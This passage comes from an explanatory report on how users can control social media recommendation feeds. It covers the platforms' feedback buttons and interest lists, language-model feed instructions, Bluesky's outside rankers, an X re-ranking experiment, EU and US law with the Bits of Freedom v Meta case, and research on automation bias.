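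The software stores the interests a user adds or removes separately from those the model predicts, and the user's choices take precedence until the user changes them. If someone adds "painting", the software searches for painting videos, adds them to the candidate pool, temporarily raises their scores and can reserve places for them near the top. On average, 79.6% of a user's newly added interests led to at least one matching video later the same day.

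Meta also ran a randomised experiment that switched off parts of this system for different groups of users. With all the parts off, the share of new interests that received a match fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removing the search for extra candidates caused the largest loss, 13.7 points, as expected if a video outside the candidate pool can never reach the user.

There is less evidence about removing an interest, which is what the woman with the crash videos needs. In a separate experiment, Meta extended its filter to also push down ordinary recommendations resembling a removed interest. Removed interests then came back on the same day 11.8% less often than with the existing filter. This result compares two filters, so it doesn't show how often a removed interest returns.

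The list lets people see when something they watched has been wrongly listed as an interest. When 393 users rated the interests shown to them, they called about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched but weren't interested in, as could well be the case with "car crashes".

Videos that matched people's requests had a higher like rate than their other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but people also skipped them slightly more and spent 10% less time on each. A company that ranks mainly by viewing time would therefore have a commercial reason to limit how much these requests shape the feed. Guo and colleagues measured their own employer's product with data that outsiders can't obtain.

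People have had better results with feed controls since 2022, mostly if they are persistent or can name what they want more of. None of these later studies repeated Mozilla's comparison of several buttons among ordinary users, so they don't refute its low figure for everyday use of "not interested", though that figure may be out of date.

### Changing the order of the whole feed

Users who have given up on the buttons can sometimes turn off engagement ranking and see posts in chronological order. Whether this helps depends on what they disliked about the feed. Judging by the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the switch would probably please someone who wanted a calmer feed but might not please someone who wanted more interesting posts.

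Reordering a feed also doesn't change which accounts it draws from. If the woman follows three accounts that post crash videos, a chronological feed will show her everything they post, and complaining won't push those posts down, because the feed doesn't score posts. The account that posts most often will take up the most space, because the feed lacks X's discount for repeated posts by the same author. She would do better to unfollow the three accounts, which she could have done without changing the order. The same goes for any accounts she followed only because the ranked feed had recommended them.

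### Who finds and uses the controls

Many people never use the feed controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube, weighted the answers for age and sex, and estimated how many knew about each control and how many had used it to try to avoid unwanted recommendations.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it, among those who knew it and had seen unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
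|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Removal from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

Nearly everyone knew about the button that users rated least effective, but only about a third knew about the one they rated most effective. Most people who knew about "not interested" used it, so lack of awareness seems to be a bigger obstacle than indifference. The apps also don't put the option in an obvious place. YouTube placed it behind a three-dot menu at the time of Mozilla's study, and TikTok users have to open the "share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

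Negative feedback appears to be rare even among heavy viewers. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analysed behavioural data from about 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, who watched a median of 4,623 videos during the collection period. About 29% gave negative feedback on at least one video. It seems unlikely that the other 71% welcomed everything they saw.

For people who never use the controls, the company's default settings determine how the feed works. A chronological option or a well-designed list of interests affects only the users who open the menu and use it. The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of how much control users have.

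Companies could fairly easily get people to use feedback controls more. Mozilla's participants who saw the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave feedback very often. When Mozilla excluded anyone with more than 50 submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. This exclusion could bias the comparison, since the button itself affects how often people give feedback, but the ratio hardly changed. Participants with the extra button did not watch fewer videos.

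### Feeling in control

Part of the increase in feedback came from people whose button did nothing. Mozilla gave its control group a dummy button as a baseline. The experiment did not measure whether those participants felt more in control, but its results suggest how they could have. Recommendations resembling a rejected video became less common over time even without feedback, so someone who pressed the dummy button and noticed fewer such videos a month later could easily have credited the button.

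The same thing could happen when people ask for more of something. Guo and colleagues found that even with all of Instagram's special delivery steps switched off, a substantial share of newly added interests received a matching video the same day, because the ordinary ranking sometimes served one. A user in that group who typed "painting" and soon saw a painting video could reasonably think the setting had worked.

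People can also underestimate a control. Many of Mozilla's survey respondents thought the buttons did nothing, but its experiment found that they had a small effect. A fall of 11% in something that makes up a small part of the feed is nearly impossible to notice, and one video that returns is more memorable than several that never appear. User satisfaction and complaints are therefore both weak evidence of whether a control works.

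Clearer labels would make it easier for users to tell whether some controls work. Mozilla recommended that YouTube describe what a button will do, for example "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of asking users for an opinion and leaving them to guess its effect. YouTube would then have to block the topic, and users who saw it recommended again would know the control had failed.

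## Letting users choose or write the ranking themselves

Even when a button is clearly labelled, the company still controls the ranking formula. Some newer designs let users change part of the formula or replace it. A user may edit the list of interests the software has inferred about her, or write an instruction that a language model turns into changes to her feed. She may also let an outside service rank her feed. Scholars call such services *middleware* because they sit between the platform and the user.

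| | Editable list of interests | Plain-language instruction | Outside ranking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working case in 2026 | Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Threads' "Dear Algo", YouTube's custom feeds | Bluesky's custom feeds |
| Data the ranker needs | Viewing history, sorted by topic | The request and the content of each candidate post, often with viewing history | Posts, and for a personalised feed also follows and likes |
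| Who runs it and pays | The platform | The platform | Mostly volunteers |
| Typical failure | The list omits things the model has learned | The model misreads the request | The creator runs out of money or interest |

### Editing a list of interests

Users can add and remove interests on Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page. They can also tap an interest to see what kind of video Instagram files under it (Social Media Today, *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users*). This helps when a label is vague.

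Instagram's Your Algorithm page at first covered only Reels, the app's short videos. In June 2026 Instagram extended it to the main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Later that month the company was testing shortcuts for editing topics while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). The shortcuts may matter more, since so few people open settings menus.

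A list of this kind summarises in words what a model stores as numbers, but some of the patterns in those numbers have no name. Suppose the model has learned that the woman with the crash videos stops scrolling whenever a clip opens with a sudden shock. She deletes "car crashes" from her list and starts getting videos of falls and fights. Every entry on the list could be true, and it could still omit the habit she most wants to change. The 88.5% accuracy that Meta's researchers reported doesn't account for such omissions, because they asked users only about the interests on the list.

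Users also have some preferences that a list of subjects can't express. Génération-NT's *Instagram déploie le contrôle de l'algorithme des Reels* (2026) mentions complaints that Instagram's software misidentifies some content and that the page has no option to filter out AI-generated videos.

### Writing an instruction

A language model can translate a user's request once into a rule, such as a set of topics to boost and words to exclude, which ordinary software then applies to every post. Alternatively, the model can read each candidate post and judge whether it fits the request. This catches more of the posts that a rule misses because they say the same thing in different words, but it is slower and costs more to run.

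Attie, an assistant from Bluesky, takes the first approach by writing a program for the feed. In an example from Tech Times' *Bluesky Introduces Agentic AI 'Attie' That Delivers Custom Feeds Based on Preferences* (2026), a user might ask for news of upcoming console games from accounts she follows. A coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude then produces the feed. Attie started in March 2026 as an invitation-only test.

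On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a user can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. Threads then adjusts her feed for three days. The post is public, and other people can repost it to apply the request to their own feeds. Meta says this helps people discover topics, according to The Indian Express's *No more menu diving*, and it presents the short duration as suiting passing interests, such as a live basketball game. Public, short-lived requests don't suit someone trying to give up betting, who would have to post publicly every three days that she wants to stop seeing betting posts.

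YouTube lets viewers save a request as a separate feed. The company turned an earlier experiment into a full feature in September 2026, according to *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* (Keverenge, 2026). According to *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026), viewers could save three such feeds as of October, or eight if they paid for Premium, and a feed expired after 30 days without use. Rijo adds that the feature works only for signed-in viewers in the United States using English, and that YouTube is still tracking its effect on creators' views and revenue.

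YouTube's feature also requires viewers to keep their search and watch histories switched on, according to BGR's *Your YouTube Feed Can Finally Be Customized*. Viewers who turned their histories off for privacy must turn them back on to use it.

Users can't easily tell when the model has misread a vague request. One of YouTube's suggested prompts is "give me something different beyond my usual feed", and almost any unfamiliar video would seem to satisfy it. Another is for guided meditations under ten minutes, where the viewer can at least check the length. If the woman writes "fewer crashes, I'm trying to sleep", the model might remove the crash videos or fill her feed with advice about insomnia. A preview of what the new feed would include and exclude would let her catch the mistake before it took effect.

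These accounts of Threads and YouTube describe what the companies designed the features to do, but don't measure what the features change. For Instagram, Meta's own researchers provide delivery figures. Mozilla's method would suit all three well. Researchers would give some users a working instruction box and others a dummy, then compare their feeds.

### Outside rankers on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, has let outsiders rank its posts since 2023. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to an outside server, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed of academic papers, reports that Bluesky places no constraints on that list. Users can pin the feeds they like and switch between them in about a second by swiping.

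A simple feed that looks for certain words or hashtags needs only public posts. A personalised feed also needs data on whom the user follows or what she likes, which Bluesky makes public too. The privacy problem would be much worse on a network where people post only for their friends. To order a user's feed, an outside ranker would have to read what her friends wrote for her, and they would have no say in which ranker she chose. Even on Bluesky, authors may not know that a feed has picked up their posts. Someone who mentions an illness to a few followers could find that post in a feed about the illness.

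Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. They used likes as a stand-in for subscriptions because Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of 3, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its latest 500 posts.

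The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total, and the researchers found 33.2 million accounts, so at most about 4% of accounts can have liked any of these feeds. That probably understates use, because people can read a feed without liking it and many accounts are surely dormant. The figure is still low for a network that advertises "algorithmic choice". Some creators blamed Bluesky for the low use. One complained that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States.

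Creators also have less data than the platform. One tool developer said that Bluesky's own Discover feed uses clicks and views that outsiders can't collect. A creator said that Bluesky had recently begun sharing this detailed data with custom feeds. That would narrow the gap, but few creators are able to use the data. Only three of the 24 had built their own systems, and most of the others struggled even with the search patterns that the standard tools rely on.

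Hardly anyone makes money from custom feeds. The creator of one of the largest estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements, and gave away about half of it. One tool developer hosts thousands of feeds and used to cover most of the server costs with donations from about 150 sponsors, but the donations were no longer enough after a surge of new users around the American elections. If such a tool closed, the feeds it hosts would presumably stop working.

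### Re-ranking X without its cooperation

Bluesky invites outsiders to rank its posts, but researchers have re-ranked feeds on X without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model scored the political posts there, and the extension displayed the feed in a new order. This delayed the feed by about three seconds when a participant first opened it.

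The model checked posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. According to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), 1,256 American X users completed the study in the summer of 2024. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved flagged posts down in one experiment and added more of them in another, while control groups in both experiments kept their ordinary feeds.

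| Compared with the control group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees from 0 to 100 | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while browsing, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Two degrees is a small change, though the researchers equate it with about three years' growth in American partisan hostility. The confidence intervals for warmth nearly reach zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. By then, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

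The result seems to conflict less with earlier research on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta helped fund, than Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested when it presented the two as contradictory. The earlier experiments switched people to a chronological feed or changed how much they saw from their own political side, and found no effect on polarisation. Sorting posts by date differs from ranking hostile posts lower, so a chronological feed may do little for a user who wants to feel less hostile.

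The experiment shows that an outsider can re-rank a large platform's feed fast enough for ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about user control, because the researchers chose the aim of the re-ranking. When asked afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had removed nothing, to avoid concerns about censorship. Keeping participants unaware made sense in an experiment, since people who knew the aim might have adjusted their answers to fit it. In an everyday product, it would mean that someone else had chosen the user's ranking without the user being able to tell.

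Letting each user choose the aim would also cost more. When everyone shares one aim, the model can score a popular post once and reuse the score for every reader. If a million people write their own instructions, the model may have to score the same post a million times. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so the cost would grow quickly.

The extension also worked only in a desktop browser. It could reorder only the posts X had already sent, so the researchers had to take posts from other participants' feeds to show people more flagged ones. The extension sent the researchers posts by people who had never agreed to take part, which would be harder to justify for a commercial ranker.

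### Whether choice disperses power

Supporters of middleware argue that competing rankers would spread out the power over ranking that a few companies now hold. In the literature that Zhou and colleagues review, a civil rights organisation might offer one ranking and a trusted news source another, and families could pick a version suitable for children. Governments would also find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring a handful of firms.

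Bluesky's feeds partly support this. Scientists, illustrators and board game players run feeds for their own communities, with rules that no large platform would write for them. But power has also become concentrated in new places. Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024, and one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds that year. In 2026 a personalised "For You" feed, much like those on the big platforms, became the most liked custom feed. Its users can still switch to another third party's ranking without leaving Bluesky, which TikTok doesn't allow.

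Critics expect that few people will choose, and the figures from Bluesky give them some support. The usual reply is that a good default would still give people who never choose a decent feed. But whoever picks the default keeps most of the power that middleware was meant to disperse. A compromise is to let the platform's algorithm do the large-scale personalisation while users add light adjustments on top. This requires less work from users and outside rankers, but leaves more control with the platform.

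People may also choose feeds that harm them or others. In the X experiment, seeing about eleven extra flagged posts a day for a week made participants colder towards the other party. The participants hadn't asked for those posts, and people who did might react differently, but there is no obvious reason to think that choosing a hostile feed makes it harmless. Removing posts that break the rules would not be enough, because posts that are individually acceptable can still do harm together. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder could subscribe to an endless feed of dieting tips.

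An independent body could accredit rankers after checking how they handle data and what they promote, and platforms could then offer only accredited ones. But unpaid hobbyists couldn't afford much of an audit, and the accrediting body would itself become a gatekeeper. Limiting the requirement to rankers that receive private data or have many users would ease both problems. On Bluesky, a threshold of 1,000 likes would have covered 121 feeds.

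It would still be unclear who answers for a harmful feed, since the platform stores the posts, a tool runs the filter, a volunteer wrote it and the user subscribed. Even the volunteer, the most obvious candidate, may fail the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands what the system can do. Some creators admitted that they didn't fully understand their own filters and avoided changing them. But a volunteer is easier to reach than a platform's ranking team. The creator of one academic feed defended keeping posts about the bombing of hospitals because they were medically relevant. Readers who objected knew whom to argue with, though the creator still made the final decision.

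## European and American rules on user control of feeds

Bluesky designed its network so that users can switch from one ranking to another. On TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, users have only the options the company offers, unless a law requires more. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is such a law. In the United States, New York and California have passed laws on personalised feeds that apply only to minors.

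### What the Digital Services Act requires

Some of the DSA's rules give users a choice, while others apply to platforms regardless of what users choose. The strictest rules apply only to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement | Role of the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs free and informed decisions | Protects choices but doesn't create any |
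| 27 | Online platforms | Disclose the main ranking criteria, and make any ranking options easy to reach | Helps users choose among existing options |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system | Works only for users who select it |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks, such as harm to health or to minors, and reduce them | None |
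| 40 | Very large platforms | Give researchers access to data | None |

Under Article 27, platforms must state in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. The text, available in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, doesn't mention numerical weights. A video company could probably comply by telling the woman with the crash videos that viewing time counts for more than "not interested", without saying how much more. X's published weights go well beyond that. Platforms must make ranking options "directly and easily accessible" only if they have several, so a smaller platform with one ranking need not add a second.

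Article 38 fills that gap for the largest platforms, but it gives users an all-or-nothing choice. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, and a model that uses the woman's "not interested" presses to predict her tastes is almost certainly doing that. Switching profiling off may stop her viewing habits from shaping her feed, but she also loses the benefit of those presses. The article doesn't entitle her to a personalised feed that gives her stated wishes more weight. Nor does it require a chronological feed, since a list of the most popular videos would also qualify.

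Companies have challenged even this limited duty in court. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, its duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the action in November 2025.

Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to look for risks that its own design creates and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, whether or not users change their settings. According to the legal text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the platform's management must review its policies for handling these risks at least once a year, and an independent senior manager must head a compliance department that can warn the management directly. This partly meets the tracing condition, because at least one person in the company should understand both the risks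 and its legal exposure. But the head of compliance monitors the ranking and doesn't set its weights. The law firm Freshfields notes that an outside auditor must also check compliance every year.

Article 40 of the DSA could improve the evidence on feed controls. Mozilla had to recruit volunteers with a browser extension, and other teams built test accounts that TikTok sometimes banned. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status and for access to a platform's internal data. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions can also get the platform's public data, in real time where technically possible, but only to study systemic risks. In October 2025, the Commission adopted preliminary findings objecting to how TikTok gives researchers access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive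 design breaches*.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users who found the setting and selected it got the profiled feed back after closing the app, and sometimes after just moving to another section.

In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about this to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its EU subsidiary. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to change the design. When talks failed, it sued Meta in the Amsterdam District Court, as Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right to set a chronological feed*. It chose summary proceedings, in which a judge can order provisional measures quickly, because the Netherlands was to elect a new parliament on 29 October.

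The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, that a user must take an active step to select the non-profiled feed, and that moving from one part of the app to another is not a deliberate decision to undo that selection. Meta therefore overrode the user's choice when it brought back the profiled feed. The judge held that this conflicted with the wording of Article 27(3), which lets users select and change their preferred option. Making users choose again each time they opened the app also led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, which made the design manipulative under Article 25. The judge connected this autonomy to the freedom to gather information, which matters particularly before an election.

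Under the old design, someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to reselect the non-profiled feed 3,650 times a year, and would have got the profiled feed whenever she forgot. Meta could have replied that Article 27(3) doesn't expressly require a platform to remember a user's choice, and that reselecting a feed takes only a few taps. But repeating the choice is hardest for people who want the non-profiled feed because they know their resolve is weak. A user trying to give up betting could choose that feed on Sunday evening, and would then have to choose it again whenever she opened the app tired or bored.

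The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent for users in the Netherlands and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach where it had been hard to find. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes from the two arguments together that Meta never intended to comply. That seems too strong, since lawyers often make alternative arguments, each meant to succeed on its own, and the appeal court later implicitly accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic. On 28 October the court suspended the order until the end of the year. The Dutch election, which was the reason for the urgency, took place the next day with the old feeds still in place.

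Meta says it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after the suspension ended. About 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing technical faults.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March 2026, *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd. versus Stichting Bits of Freedom* (2026), dealt mostly with urgency and penalties. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, but said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The judges held that the case remained urgent after the election because it concerned a continuing breach. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum penalty of €100 million, but the judges raised it to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

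Bits of Freedom did not win on every point. The court rejected its argument that users wouldn't understand the small "v" beside Instagram's "For You" label, which opens a menu with the other feed, because the symbol is common enough for users to understand. Bits of Freedom also complained that choosing the non-profiled feed removed useful functions from the app, but the judges didn't decide this because it had not attached a claim to the complaint.

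In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed in cassation to the Dutch Supreme Court. The appeal is pending. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and won't reassess the facts. According to Fabbri, a victory for Meta could return Dutch users to the version of the feed that the rest of the EU still has.

Meta also maintains that such questions belong to the European Commission and other European-level regulators, not national courts. The argument has some practical force, because Dutch users already have a different interface from users in Belgium, and a company could end up with several versions if courts elsewhere disagreed with the one in Amsterdam. But Fabbri considers it legally unsound because the DSA doesn't leave enforcement to regulators alone. When he wrote, the Commission had still not officially explained what Article 27(3) requires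 of an interface, so users who had to wait for its explanation would have kept a feed that reset itself.

Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many Dutch users have selected the non-profiled feed since January. The Commission also lacks this kind of information, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people switch to such feeds, give explicit feedback or change other settings. Few people open settings menus, so the Dutch number may well be small. The ruling still makes the option far more useful to those who select it, because they now have to find it only once.

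### YouTube's watch history

The network European Digital Rights (EDRi) filed a complaint about YouTube with the Belgian telecoms regulator in March 2026. The main issue is whether a company may make the non-profiled option worse in other ways. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) describes what a user had to do in February to get recommendations without profiling.

The user had to turn off YouTube History, which records the videos she has watched and lets her find them again. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the screens showed that a non-profiled option existed, and one displayed a warning that she might lose personalised features across Google's services. Her homepage then showed only a prompt to turn the history back on, which took two clicks. YouTube still showed recommendations beside a video once she started it, and EDRi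 presumes that these didn't use profiling.

The Brussels Times describes YouTube's alternative homepage as a selection of random popular videos. EDRi's account is more reliable because it rests on screenshots of each step, and a page of popular videos is one of the remedies EDRi requests. EDRi also wants YouTube to separate the feed setting from the watch history and to put a switch on the homepage, as LinkedIn does with its choice between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first".

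The complaint seems strongest on Article 27(3), since an option hardly seems directly accessible if users must already know about it and look for it under another name. The blank homepage is a less clear case. Google could argue that a page without recommendations involves no profiling, and some users, such as the woman who loses her evenings to crash videos, might prefer an empty page to a list of what is popular. But Article 38 requires a non-profiled option for *each* recommender system, and showing nothing does not seem to count as recommending without profiling.

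EDRi also suggests, less convincingly, that the law could require the non-profiled feed to be the default. It concedes that the DSA doesn't say so explicitly and derives the duty from Articles 25 and 27(3). But Article 38 requires "at least one option", which would be an odd way to describe a default. Article 25 also doesn't cover practices that fall under EU data protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices, as Prighter's *Article 25 Online interface design and organisation* explains. Google might argue that the warnings about watch history concern personal data and so fall outside Article 25.

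The Dutch ruling only partly supports EDRi's complaint, because YouTube saves the user's decision but repeatedly asks her to reverse it. Article 25(3) lists repeated requests for a choice that a user has already made among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines. EDRi takes this as a sign that legislators considered such requests incompatible with the article. YouTube didn't respond to The Brussels Times's request for comment. EDRi expected the Belgian regulator to pass the complaint to Ireland, where a decision could take some time.

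### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The Dutch case and the YouTube complaint both concern a user's right to leave the profiled feed. In 2026 the Commission began to object to the profiled feed itself, relying on the duties to assess and reduce risks.

The first findings concerned addictive design. On 6 February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission thought TikTok's tools for limiting screen time did little because users could easily dismiss them. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

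On 10 July the European Commission preliminarily reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It asked Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" and to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. It also found that parental controls work only for parents with enough technical knowledge, time and patience. A separate investigation into whether Meta's feeds draw minors into ever more of the same content was still open then.

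The November findings deal most directly with how the feed ranks videos. On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit choices. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on those choices, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

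The invented scores for the crash video and the guitar lesson show what removing viewing time from the formula could change. With viewing time included, the crash video still ranked first after the woman complained, by 0.50 to 0.35. Without it, the crash video's score falls to −0.20 and the guitar lesson's to 0.05, so pressing the button once is enough to put the guitar lesson first. If she had never complained, the crash video would still lead by 0.20 to 0.05 because of its predicted likes and shares. Removing viewing time would make the button more powerful for people who use it but might do much less for those who don't.

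It could even do some harm. The software also uses viewing time to detect when someone skips a video, and skipping is the only way many people reject anything. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found, skipping alone already reduces how often an unwanted subject appears. A feed that ignored viewing time would presumably ignore skips as well, and would have to rely on likes, shares and comments, which can also favour upsetting material. TikTok could keep quick skips as a negative signal and stop counting long viewing as a positive one. That would deal with the woman's problem and still let people who never press a button reject videos by skipping them.

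TikTok says the November findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The tests by Kaplan and colleagues partly support both sides, because the button worked but its effect could fade once an account started watching the subject again.

None of these findings is final. Each company may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

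The legal basis is also open to dispute. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, called the basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and argued that the decision made more sense as strategy and symbolism. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to reduce risks by effective and proportionate means, but concluding that a platform must remove one particular ranking signal takes a further step. In The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*, a senior EU official acknowledges that the target is TikTok's engagement-based business model. An adult who enjoys an endless, closely personalised feed could fairly object that nobody consulted her. The best answer is probably that viewers who can't easily stop don't choose the feed in any strong sense either, and that a right to opt out protects only those who use it.

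### American feed laws for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, reverse the European default for children. Platforms may not use information about minors or their devices to rank other people's posts for them unless a parent consents. Minors can still search for videos and see posts from accounts they follow.

| | European Union | New York and California |
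|---|---|---|
| Who gets a feed without profiling | Any user of a very large platform | Minors |
| The default | The platform decides, usually a profiled feed | A non-profiled feed |
| Who can change it | The user | A parent |

The American laws give the parent more control than the child, and they give adults no right to a different feed. They also depend on platforms knowing how old their users are. California's restriction at first covers only users the platform actually knows are minors, but from January 2027 platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages. New York's attorney general published draft rules for applying that state's law in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she completes them.

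NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It compares ranking posts to a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning for feeds that apply a company's own content standards, but did not decide whether it extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A federal appeals court considered that question in September 2025 and left California's limits on personalised feeds in place. It held that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how the particular algorithm works, so a trade association couldn't bring the claim on behalf of all its members. But it blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default.

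X's published code suggests that the distinction could be hard to apply. Its predictions respond to users' behaviour, which makes the feed look like the kind the Supreme Court set aside. But someone at X decided how much each reaction should count, and that looks more like a judgement about what the service is for. A company that wants its feed protected as speech would benefit from emphasising such decisions, but doing so would make it harder to claim elsewhere that the feed only reflects what users want.

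The objection also concerns readers. Minors have free-speech rights too, and a teenager who doesn't know which accounts to follow may never find posts that a personalised feed would have shown her. Age checks also affect adults, who may have to prove their age to use an ordinary feed. Supporters reply that the laws don't remove any posts or change search. This answers the charge of censorship fairly well, but it doesn't address the burden on adults.

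States can also obtain changes by suing companies over harm to children. In September 2026, to avoid a trial, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

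## Why people over-rely on decision aids and how this is measured

The operator of a decision-support tool can usually reject its advice, whereas the user of a feed may have a choice only because the law requires it. The caseworker in the benefits office can pay a claim with a fraud score of 87, but he may follow the score even when the file shows it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is called *under-reliance*. Much of the early research on over-reliance comes from aviation, because pilots had automatic warnings and checklists long before caseworkers had fraud scores.

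### Errors of commission and omission

An operator commits an error of *commission* when he follows wrong advice despite contradictory information, for example if the caseworker holds an honest claim because of the 87. He commits an error of *omission* when he misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, for example if the caseworker pays a claim with forged payslips. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) attributes both errors to people relying on the automated cue instead of looking at the information themselves.

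In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half with the aid. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

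*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid failed to announce six of these 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
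|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Received none |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so the experiment does not justify removing it. But they often failed on events that students without it almost never missed. A tool in a benefits office could similarly raise the number of correct decisions while harming claimants whom an unaided caseworker would have treated correctly.

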